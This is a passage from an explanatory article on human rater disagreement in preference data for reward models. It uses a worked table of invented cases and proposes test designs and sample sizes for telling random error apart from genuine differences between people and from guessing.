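Discarding weak preferences can also remove useful information. Wang and colleagues found that training only on the 10% of pairs with the largest reward gaps did not produce the best reward model, probably because the model overfitted to easy examples. A 60 to 40 split may reflect a small but real difference in quality, and many such pairs together can show which of two similar models is better.

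Raters can disagree because the instructions are unclear, which researchers can fix by rewriting them, or because an item does not contain enough information to judge. Replacing the raters would fix neither problem, but Harvey and colleagues, who draw this distinction, note that project managers often respond to low agreement by rejecting raters' work and refusing to pay for it.

### Data that would tell the causes apart

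Agreement between raters can be identical under all three explanations. In the invented cases below, two raters always agree 68% of the time.

| | Random error | Difference between people | No preference on many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Every rater picks the better response 80% of the time | On each pair, 80% of people always pick one response and 20% always pick the other | Everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest |
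| Two raters agree | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One rater repeats their choice | 68% | 100% | 68% |
| Four raters split two to two | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| Majorities from two separate panels of five agree | 89% | 89% | 68% |

Having the same people judge the same outputs again shows which differences between them are stable, and adding more raters separates random error from guessing. Offering a tie option also helps, because people without a preference should choose it more often than people who have one.

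Reliability measurements cannot distinguish a rater's preference from a mistake the rater makes every time. For example, someone who does not know what a linear graph is may choose the false definition on both occasions. Researchers can detect such mistakes by planting errors in responses, or by pointing out a real error and letting raters choose again. Because some raters may switch out of deference, a comparison group should receive an equally confident comment about a harmless detail. The difference between the two groups' switching rates shows what share of raters switched because of the error itself.

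Four raters judging each of 300 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to start. The share of even splits would have a margin of error of about 4 to 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 15% from 24%. If each rater later judged a quarter of their pairs again, the 300 repeats would give a test-retest rate to within about 5 points, or somewhat less precisely if a few raters supplied most of the repeats.
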